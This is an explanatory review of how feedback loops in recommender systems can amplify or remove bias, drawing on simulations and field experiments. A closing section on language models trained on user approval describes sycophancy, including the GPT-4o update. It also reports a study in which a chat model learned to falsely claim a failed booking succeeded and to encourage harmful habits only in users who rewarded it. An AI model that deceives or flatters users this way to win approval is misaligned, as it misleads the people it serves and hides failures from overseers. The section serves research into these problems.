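| Sampling | Who uses the system | People give up on a voice assistant that can't understand their accent | One group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | What people are like | News recommendations shift readers' opinions | Interests moved towards the extremes |
| Feature | What the records say about people | Repaying a loan improves a credit score | An error in the records of one group disappeared |
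| Model | Which cases the model learns from | An employer finds out only how the people it hired perform | Predictions improved quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result that the model is predicting | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Predictions ended up about 0.2 away from users' true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The patrols in the urn model are a model loop, because the officer records crimes only in the district visited. One decision can also start several loops. Refusing a loan may leave an applicant poorer, discourage similar people from applying, and keep the lender from learning whether the applicant would have repaid.

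People sometimes respond strategically, creating feedback loops that Pagan and colleagues call adversarial. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will study harder and become better qualified. Others will practise for the entrance test without learning anything else, which improves only their records.

The feature loop shows how feedback can remove a bias. The two groups were equally interested in the item on average, but the system's records initially understated one group's interest by 0.2. As users responded to recommendations, the system replaced its faulty records with records of their actual behaviour. After 50,000 steps, the error had almost vanished.

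In the sampling loop, the simulation mentioned earlier where only users with a favourable decision stay, most of the fall from 504 users to 89 could have happened in one step rather than gradually. The system recommended the item only to users whose predicted interest was above 0.5, and everyone else left. Average interest was 0.3 in the group that shrank and 0.7 in the other. If interest followed a normal distribution with the spread that Pagan and colleagues chose, about 9% of the first group and 91% of the second were above 0.5. Removing everyone else once would leave the first group with about 9% of the remaining users, close to the 8.9% it had at the end of the simulation.

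Engineers call a feedback loop "positive" if it strengthens its own input. Such a loop doesn't have to make a bias grow forever, if only because a share can't exceed 100%. Pagan and colleagues think it is more useful to ask where a system settles than whether its loop is positive. Most of the loops they simulated reached a stable state, which in several cases was biased.

### Recommenders with simulated audiences

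*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compared six recommenders under the same conditions. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items appeared in every round. One recommender chose at random, and another, the "ideal" one, knew exactly what each user would enjoy. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90.

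To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one whom the recommender considered most similar and calculated

overlap = items that both had used / items that either had used

If two people have each used ten items and share five, their overlap is 5/15, or about 33%. People with similar tastes should share some items, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations.

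After a single round of training, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes warranted. This excess similarity grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. Users who enjoyed their choices least also tended to become the most like other users.

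In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiment in new software from the published description alone and ran it 400 times for each recommender. Repeated training again homogenized users much more than single training, though the results were not identical to the original ones. So the finding is probably not due to a programming error or a few unusual runs, but it could still be due to the assumptions about users that both versions share.

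These users have fixed tastes, choose exactly one item in every round and never return to an item. Before choosing, they know on average 98% of how much they will enjoy it. They also pay close attention to the order of the list. Each user picks the item with the highest value of

expected enjoyment × (position in the list)^−0.8

An item in tenth place therefore has to look more than six times as enjoyable as the one at the top. Chaney and colleagues say their results also held with other formulas for the effect of position.

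In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 MovieLens users had given to 3,706 films. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users accepted some of the recommended films, and the program estimated the ratings they would have given. With all three recommenders, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from one round to the next.

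Mansoury and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this. If a recommender adds *K* new choices to *D* existing ones, and the new choices are more popular by an amount θ (theta), then

new average popularity = old average popularity + θ × *K*/(*D* + *K*)

Average popularity therefore rises as long as θ is positive, the same condition as in the patrol example. The argument assumes, and so can't show, that recommended films are always more popular than the films already in users' records. The simulation is better evidence on that point.

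The mix of genres in men's and women's records also became more alike, and women's records changed more than men's. Women were 28% of the users and had given a quarter of the ratings. Mansoury and colleagues suggest that the recommenders mostly picked films that men had rated, and that these films then entered women's records.

But in this simulation, users' chance of accepting a film depends only on its place in the list, so a woman who can't stand war films is as likely to accept one in first place as a woman who loves them. Mansoury and colleagues say that the system's picture of users' tastes changes, but the tastes themselves do not. It is hard to tell from this simulation how fast that picture would change with real users.

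### Weak preferences fade and strong ones grow

The same recommender can shrink one bias and enlarge another. In *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018) simulated 1,000 users and 1,000 items in two categories, with half of the users preferring each category. The recommender used collaborative filtering, suggesting to each user ten items that the 50 most similar users had chosen. Users accepted about seven of the ten, and the recommender added these choices to its records before the next round.

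When 60% of each group's original choices were in its favourite category, that share stayed about the same over five rounds. Weaker preferences faded, so the groups became more alike, while stronger preferences grew and the groups moved apart.

This happens because the strength of users' preferences affects who counts as similar. If preferences are weak, a user's 50 nearest neighbours come from both groups, and their choices pull the recommendations towards the middle. If preferences are strong, nearly all the neighbours come from the user's own group, so the system recommends more of what that group already likes. When the original preference was 80%, almost all the recommendations came from the favourite category.

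If 55% of a group's choices really are in one category, recommendations that ignore this are less accurate for that group, so fading is not necessarily fair. Bias can also spread from one group to another. When only one group had a preference, the recommender pushed both groups towards that group's favourites. When both groups had preferences of 70%, a group that made up 30% of users or less received recommendations closer to the larger group's taste.

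Tsintzou and colleagues found a similar pull in one round of recommendations based on MovieLens records. They looked at action and romance films, which were about equally numerous. Women had chosen romance 1.03 times as often as its share of these films would predict. In their recommendations, the factor fell to 0.85. There were 981 men and only 278 women, but this imbalance explains only part of the drop, since the factor was still only 0.92 with 278 of each. The men had a much stronger preference for action, and this influenced what the women were shown.

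### Variety over two simulated years

A recommender might introduce each person to new things while steering everyone towards the same things. Researchers call this the diversity paradox and disagree about whether it happens. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested it with purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm.

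They simulated two years with eight recommenders, retraining each one every month. An adoption rate determined how often users followed recommendations, from never (0) to always (1). They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all their consumption goes to a single item. A higher coefficient means less variety.

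At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon the effect was weaker and depended on the recommender. A few months earlier, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had concluded from Amazon data alone that the loop increases variety for individual users.

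The 2026 study also tracked each simulation month by month. Variety fell over time on both services at every adoption rate, and the team now calls the apparent gains "illusory".

That goes too far, because the fall in variety over time doesn't show that recommendations caused it. Variety also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody was following recommendations. On Last.fm, users who followed more recommendations had more varied listening at both the start and the end of the simulation. Everyone's variety declined, but these users had more of it than they would have had without a recommender.

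The way the simulated users choose may explain the decline. When they ignore the recommender, they pick from a list in which 40% of the items are ones they have often chosen before, 40% are generally popular, and 20% are new to them. Past choices therefore make the same choices more likely, as in the urn, even without an algorithm. The measure may also contribute, because someone who has bought three things once each has a perfectly even record, and a repeat purchase makes it less even.

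The results for users as a group give clearer evidence about recommenders. On Amazon, purchases generally became more concentrated on a few products as the adoption rate rose. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. For three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between users' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, the overlap never rose by more than about 15%, and with one recommender, ItemKNN, it fell slightly. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this partly to the catalogue, which had far more artists per listener than Amazon's had products per customer. On both services, the growth in concentration slowed as the simulation went on.

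### Can simulated users say no?

In several of these simulations, users who take a recommendation do so without consulting their own tastes. Mansoury and colleagues' users choose according to the order of the list. Tsintzou and colleagues' users accept an item with a probability that depends on the recommender's score for it, and Barlacchi and colleagues' users choose among recommended items in the same way. If the recommender is wrong about someone, the data from these choices will tend to confirm its mistake.

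Suppose a recommender wrongly estimates that 80% of the films a woman wants to watch are comedies, when she likes comedies and dramas equally. It offers her eight comedies and two dramas. If she picks films from the list at random, about 80% of the new entries in her record will be comedies, and the error will persist. If she picks two comedies and both dramas, half of the new entries will be dramas and the error will shrink. In Pagan and colleagues' feature loop, the system also recorded users' true interest, and its initial error disappeared.

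The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study have tastes of their own, but repeated training still made their behavior more alike. So the effect doesn't require users who accept whatever is recommended, although it may require users who are strongly influenced by the order of the list.

*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes modelling users realistically as at least as hard as building a good recommender, and proposes using simulated users to test extreme cases instead. The other simulations can sensibly be read this way too, as tests of what a loop can do if people behave in a certain way. Finding out how people do behave requires studies of real platforms. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies and found very little consistency in what they measured, so two studies that seem to disagree about "filter bubbles" may be measuring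 different things.

Comparisons between recommenders within one simulation are more reliable, because the simulated users follow the same rules with each recommender. On the Amazon data, SpectralCF concentrated purchases almost entirely on the most popular products, while ItemKNN also increased sales of less popular ones. Both started from the same purchase records, so the records alone can't explain the difference.

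## What do studies of real platforms find?

The best evidence on what recommenders do in practice comes from experiments in which a platform randomly gives some users one recommender and others a different one, or none. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups must come from the recommender and not from the users' tastes. These experiments leave little doubt that recommenders change what people consume, but their results differ on whether recommenders concentrate consumption on fewer items.

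### A shop and a music service

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyses a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The experiment covered 1.1 million visitors and about 82,000 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations. The others saw a panel on each product page that used collaborative filtering to list either what people who viewed the product had also viewed, or what people who bought it had also bought.

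Both made sales more concentrated. Among people who saw the purchase-based panel, the best-selling product subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% among people who saw no recommendations. The top five subcategories accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Purchases by a small group can look more concentrated by chance, and only about 2,000 people who saw this panel bought anything, so Lee and Hosanagar used random samples of the control group to correct for the difference in group size.

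Individual shoppers bought, if anything, a wider range of things. They combined purchases from each of the top five subcategories with purchases from an average of 36 other subcategories without recommendations, and 52 with the purchase-based panel. Lee and Hosanagar argue that the panel led people to explore, but led similar people to the same products. The simulations tried to reproduce this diversity paradox.

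Sales of less popular products also rose, though by less than sales of popular ones. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 11 while a bestseller goes from 100 to 130, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%. Its maker earns more money despite losing market share, so a more concentrated market does not show that the recommender harmed small producers.

A 2019 experiment on Spotify had nearly the opposite result. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied about 853,000 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, their home screens offered ten "Podcasts to Try". In one group, a neural network chose the ten based mainly on each person's music history. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their own sex, age group and country.

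The personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts and spread its listening more evenly across them. The Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts was 0.642 with personalisation and 0.692 without. But the average listener played a narrower range of podcast categories. Holtz and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when someone listens to only one category and rises as listening spreads over more. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group.

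That last comparison is not quite fair, because personalisation drew in 36% more listeners, and the extra listeners may have had narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found that personalisation led them to listen to a narrower range too.

The retailer's recommender concentrated sales without narrowing individuals' choices, while Spotify's narrowed individuals' choices without concentrating listening. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures explain the conflicting results. Different measures can't fully explain the conflict, because both teams calculated the Gini coefficient and still got conflicting results.

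### Compared with what?

A more likely reason is that the control groups saw different things. Suppose a service's biggest hit gets 10% of plays when nobody sees any recommendations, 30% when everyone sees a popularity list, and 20% when everyone sees personalised picks. Personalisation would double the hit's share compared with no recommendations, the control in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, but cut it by a third compared with a popularity list, the control in Spotify's.

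Lee and Hosanagar considered using a bestseller list as the comparison but decided against it because no retailer they knew of showed one on its product pages. Their choice is sensible for measuring what changes when a shop adds a recommender. A company that already shows everyone the same popular items needs the comparison with a bestseller list.

The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten was in that position. Editors placed some articles on its front page by hand, and a ranking formula filled most of the rest. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, report what happened when the paper made this ranking slightly personal. Each part of the score runs from 0 to 100:

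old score = 0.5 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × click rate on the front page

new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × personal score

The personal score came from collaborative filtering. Suppose a popular article has an old score of 72.5 and a less popular one has 57.5. If a reader's personal scores for the two articles are 20 and 100, the new scores are 62 and 66, so the less popular article moves ahead. The personal score can overturn a lead of up to 25 points in the old score.

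The test ran for 34 days in the winter of 2023–24 with about 58,000 subscribers. On an average day, the group with the old ranking saw 142 different articles and the group with the new one saw 245. The share of readers' clicks that went to popular articles fell from 87.6% to 84.0%. Readers also clicked on 60% of the articles they saw, up from 52%.

Holzleitner and colleagues also report that the average popularity of recommended articles fell by 16% over the whole test, but roughly three quarters of that fall occurred because readers with the new ranking scrolled less. They calculated average popularity by dividing the number of times that articles appeared on readers' screens by the number of different articles, and less scrolling reduced the total number of appearances by 12%. The share of clicks on popular articles is better evidence, and it changed by less than four percentage points.

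Even this change may not be due to personalisation itself, because adding the personal score reduced the weight on popularity from 50% to 40%. Adding any score unrelated to popularity, even a random number, would probably have moved some less popular articles up.

Still, the result suggests that collaborative filtering does not always favour what is already popular. The old formula also created a feedback loop, because clicks raised an article's position and a higher position brought more clicks. Collaborative filtering, Stinson's main example of a biased method, weakened that loop. It did not remove the cold-start problem, since the model learned only from articles with at least 100 clicks.

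Personalisation can also be compared with a human editor's choices. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, a paper by Claussen, Peukert and Sen cited by Holtz and colleagues, reports an experiment on a news website in which personalisation narrowed what individual readers read, even in parts of the site that were not personalised. An editor makes one selection for all readers, which will usually include subjects that a given reader would not have picked.

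Studies that use the same baseline can still disagree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two experiments by Matt and others on an online music store, in which the control group saw no recommendations. Collaborative filtering made sales more diverse in the first experiment but less diverse in the second, which included more types of recommender.

None of these baselines is quite right for judging whether a recommender is neutral. To find out whether it favours popular items more than its users do, researchers would need to know what people would choose if every item were equally easy to find. Real shops and newspapers make some items easier to find than others, and a site without recommendations still has a front page, a search engine and advertisements.

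### The sleep reminders

The strongest field evidence on how a recommender relearns comes from a campaign that went wrong. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

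The platform gives every video a score for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. For a random 10% of users, it added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The campaign lasted eight days, and Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the users in the bonus group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

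The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. The group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.2% more time overall. Only about one in six of them received a reminder because of the bonus. If the bonus affected only those people, it increased their time on the app by about 93% at night and 13.5% overall.

Eight weeks after the campaign, night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Total use stayed up to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. These effects came from changing at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day.

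Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them such videos, so it had little evidence that could correct the estimate, as with Film B in the earlier example. The bonus acted as forced exploration, making the system show videos it did not rank highest. Some users responded well, and the system learned from their responses and kept recommending related videos after the bonus ended.

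Changes in the feeds support this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the first group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of anime 2.5% higher. Videos about books lost 2.4% of their share and videos about cars 1.8%. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment.

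After the reminders, users became more likely to watch what the system showed them in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrities. This is evidence against the rival explanation that the reminders advertised celebrities and made people want more of that kind of entertainment, which should have raised interest particularly in related categories. The campaign also does not seem to have simply made people fonder of the app, because they spent no more time on its live streams, which the experiment did not affect.

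There are reasons for doubt, however. Celebrity videos themselves gained only 0.6% after the campaign. Since they made up about 2% of the feed, that is roughly one extra video in every 8,500, a very small increase if the system had just learned that users liked celebrities. Luo and colleagues also predicted that feeds would change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated differences between groups of users are in the predicted direction, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

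The longer nights could also have caused the changes in the feeds, rather than resulted from them. The platform uses the time of day when it scores videos. If people watch more gaming videos at 3 a.m. than at noon, anyone who stays up later will receive more of them, even if the system has learned nothing new about that person.

The experiment randomised who received the bonus, but not whether the platform learned from their responses. A third group could have received the bonus while the platform kept their responses out of its training data. If their night use had returned to normal as soon as the campaign ended, retraining would be the obvious explanation for the lasting effect. Without such a group, retraining is a plausible explanation that fits much of the evidence.

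If this is correct, the experiment shows that a real recommender kept using a mistaken estimate until something outside the feedback loop corrected it. The correction made the recommendations more accurate, but it also kept users awake, which the people running the campaign had not wanted.

### Feeds on X and Bluesky

X users can choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues were able to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one.

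In an experiment described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), switching X's algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment found no effect on which party they supported. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions comparably to the left.

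This asymmetry seems to arise because the algorithm changed which accounts users followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that it promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news media. People on the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching it off. A chronological feed consists largely of posts from accounts the user follows, so theirs still differed from the one they would have had if they had never used the algorithm.

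This makes the chronological feed a poor baseline for anyone who has already spent time on the algorithmic one. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that earlier large experiments, including a collaboration with Meta, found that switching to a chronological feed had little effect on people's political attitudes. But those experiments could not show whether the algorithm had influenced those attitudes beforehand.

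Random assignment separates the effect of X's algorithm from users' own inclinations, but it does not show why the algorithm promoted conservative posts. The cause could be a company decision, other users' behaviour, or the learning rule. The experiment also tested the 2023 feed, which may differ substantially from the one whose code X published in 2026.

*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examines Bluesky, a social network where users can subscribe to many different feeds. It looks at cases where several people posted exactly the same text at about the same time, so the wording can't explain differences in how a feed treated the posts. In a third of these cases, a feed included one copy and left out another. In 6.8% of them, one copy reached the top ten while another did not appear at all.

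An author's history on the feed partly predicted whether a copy was included. When the copies were no more than 30 minutes apart, an author whom the feed had not shown before was 27 percentage points less likely to have a copy included. This is consistent with past exposure leading to more exposure, but authors' histories were not randomly assigned. Authors with a long record on a feed probably have more followers and get quicker responses, and some feeds may accept posts only from certain people.

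The better-placed copy received 66% of the exposure on average. That figure alone doesn't show a strong bias, because the better-placed copy gets at least half by definition. Even if a feed ordered identical posts by tossing a coin, one of them would come out ahead each time.

### Google Scholar and citations

A similar difficulty affects the popular claim that Google Scholar has concentrated citations on papers that are already famous. The suggested mechanism is a feedback loop in which heavily cited papers tend to appear near the top of the search results, so researchers read and cite them, which keeps them near the top.

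The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the claim is observational. Google Scholar became available to everyone in late 2004, so there is no randomly assigned control group of researchers without it. Other changes could have caused a rise in concentration after that date. Journals were moving online, which made well-known papers easier to obtain regardless of the search engine used. Universities were paying more attention to citation counts, which gave researchers a reason to cite strategically. The number of papers was also growing fast. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and its members still have time to read only 100 each, they may rely more on famous names and colleagues' suggestions, which would also concentrate citations.

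Measured citation concentration can also rise without any change in what researchers cite, for example when a database adds thousands of papers that nobody cites. A better test would be to show researchers the same search results in different random orders and record which papers they went on to cite.

### Experiments that vary the retraining

Most field experiments are good tests of how recommendations change what people do, but not of how those changes affect the next model. The table shows what the four largest recommendation experiments varied and what happened to the model during each one.

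| Experiment | Length | What differed between groups | Retraining during the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | 2 weeks | Whether people saw recommendations | Every three days |
| Holtz and colleagues | 2 weeks | Personalised picks or a popularity list | None |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | 34 days | Whether a personal score counted for 20% of the ranking | Every three hours |
| Luo and colleagues | 8 days, plus 8 weeks of follow-up | A bonus for one kind of video | In batches |

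Spotify froze its recommendations before the experiment began, so feedback during the experiment could not have caused the concentration that Holtz and colleagues measured. After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly. People's habits did not seem to change permanently, but the experiment can't show what would have happened if the model had kept learning from them.

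The retailer did retrain its model, but on data from the whole website. More than three quarters of the visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations, so most of the new data probably came from people the model had not influenced. A shop that showed its recommendations to everyone would have a stronger feedback loop.

When both groups' behaviour trains the same model, comparing the groups can also miss some of the effect. Suppose retraining on one group's clicks raises a hit song's share of plays by five percentage points in both groups. The comparison would then show no difference, even though the loop has changed what everybody hears. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that it makes their estimates more likely to be too low than too high.

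Bots avoid the problem because a few of them can hardly affect a large platform's model, but for the same reason they can't be used to study how retraining on millions of people's responses changes the model. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) proposes a way to separate a user's preferences from the recommender's response to a given history. Four bots first watch the same videos, so that YouTube has the same record for each. A control bot then continues with the user's own choices, while the others pick from the recommendations by fixed rules. If the control bot's videos average 0.6 on a scale of partisanship and a rule-following bot's average 0.4, the user's choices account for the difference of 0.2.

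A direct test of that loop would require a platform to divide its users into separate populations, each with its own model. The platform could retrain one model on responses to that model's recommendations and another on responses to items chosen partly at random, and let both run for months. Some users would get worse recommendations, and outside researchers can't run such an experiment themselves. Barlacchi and colleagues cite limited access to companies' data and short observation periods as reasons researchers so often use simulations. Freezing one of the models would be easier, but a frozen model can't learn about new songs or articles, so after a few months the experiment would mostly measure how out of date that model was.

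## Do language models pick up bias by learning from users' approval?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn partly from people's opinions of their answers, much as recommenders learn from people's responses to recommendations. Many researchers think this teaches chatbots sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when the users are wrong. It may also make a model's answers more alike, so that users mostly hear the majority's view. Researchers disagree about how much of these effects comes from the people who judge the answers and how much the training adds.

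A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Preference training usually comes next. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes it in three steps. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

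Learning from people's approval resembles the recommender loop, because people can judge only what the model has written. If it never gives a blunt answer, nobody can show that they would have preferred one. But developers often hire the raters, who may have no personal stake in the answers. The cycle is also slower. Aftenposten retrained its recommender every few hours, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. During training, the reward model also scores most answers without anyone reading them, so the language model can learn to exploit a flaw in the scores that a human reader would have noticed.

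### The GPT-4o update

Some developers also train on ratings from ordinary users, which makes the process more like a recommender's. OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o that it began releasing on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

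OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It added that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

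The checks before release failed for a similar reason. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the users' response. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a trial that measures thumbs-up clicks will count it as an improvement.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Even by OpenAI's account, they were only part of the cause. Users tended to favour agreeable answers, and the weight developers gave to each signal determined how much that preference could influence the model.

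### Training on users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions from users. The models said "bye!" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave love reactions when ending a conversation, so the reward model linked the reaction with endings. The most strongly optimised model said goodbye even to people who had typed gibberish or just "ok".

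The records accurately showed that happy users had been saying goodbye, but contained no evidence that people wanted the chatbot to end the conversation. The mistake was treating something that accompanied satisfaction as a cause of it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small chat model trained on feedback from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error. Over several rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. The users presumably wanted a ticket, but when they rated the model, they couldn't tell a real booking from a false claim.

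In another scenario, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging their habits, it learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a check of its average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Williams and colleagues point out that this cycle of deployment and retraining is standard for recommender systems. But the simulated users were language models following instructions, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but not how often real people give it.

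### From a slight preference to near-certainty

Preference training can exaggerate a lean even when the raters understand what they are judging. Suppose that someone shows a chatbot a mediocre poem, and the model is equally likely to praise it or criticise it. Of the raters, 55% prefer the praise. The usual reward model turns their odds into a difference in score:

score for praise − score for criticism = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2

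Training then looks for the model that maximises

average score − β × distance from the original model

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues prove that the best solution raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β:

new odds of praise = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(1/β)

When β is 0.1, the power is 10 and the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the model praises the poem 88% of the time. Slocum and colleagues say β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the model would give praise with different groups of raters.

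| Raters who prefer praise | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split. The raters' choices are the same across each row while the output changes with β, so the optimisation accounts for the difference between columns. This is bias amplification, as with the photographs of cooks, because the optimisation exaggerates a preference the raters already have and adds nothing when they are evenly divided.

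The increase also depends on how often the original model gave praise. If it had praised such poems 1% of the time, β = 0.1 would raise that to only 7%. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the general result that training has little to amplify when the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

The formula describes the best possible solution to the training problem, which real training may not reach. Exaggerating the majority's preference is also not always harmful. If 55% of raters prefer a correct proof and the others have misread it, everyone should want a model that nearly always gives the correct proof. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. The training doesn't distinguish mistakes from real differences in taste.

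### What raters prefer

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much raters favour agreement in three public datasets. The first contains choices made by crowdworkers, the second contains votes from people comparing models on the website Chatbot Arena, and the third, Community Alignment, contains choices made by people from five countries. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

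Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the theory that models learn flattery from human feedback, because the preference is slight and often strongest where the user is right. That is a fair point about the raters, but training could enlarge a slight preference. With β = 0.1, the formula would turn 59% into 97%. Real answers differ in much more than agreeableness, so such an extreme result is unlikely, but the size of the preference in the data is a poor guide to its effect on the model.

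The results also depend on who rates the answers. When users made a moral claim that was wrong, the more agreeable answer's win rate was higher than its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points among the crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

Shapira and colleagues studied the next step, the reward models. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave agreement the higher average score. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates rose, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward models favored it and less common on the others.

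They conclude that the bias comes from the raters, and that optimisation can amplify it but doesn't create it. They also conjecture that flattery will be worse when people rate replies to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. The results for moral claims on Chatbot Arena fit this conjecture. The overall figures support it less, since the crowdworkers favoured agreeable answers about as strongly as Chatbot Arena's users did.

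Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played down these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

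### When flattery appears during training

If preference training were the main source of flattery, models should show little of it before that training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three families of small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy in three ways: how much the models abandoned correct answers when the user objected, agreed with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

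Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four and left one unchanged, so the average change was close to zero. Most of the flattery in advice was already there by the end of instruction tuning, when scores had risen from 41–53% to 75–84%.

These results are strong evidence that preference training alone is not to blame, at least in small models. They are weaker evidence about human approval, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the text used for instruction tuning. Raters' leanings may have reached the small models that way, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also report, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, that one of the three families, Olmo 3, learned partly from pairs of answers that GPT models,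 rather than people, had judged.

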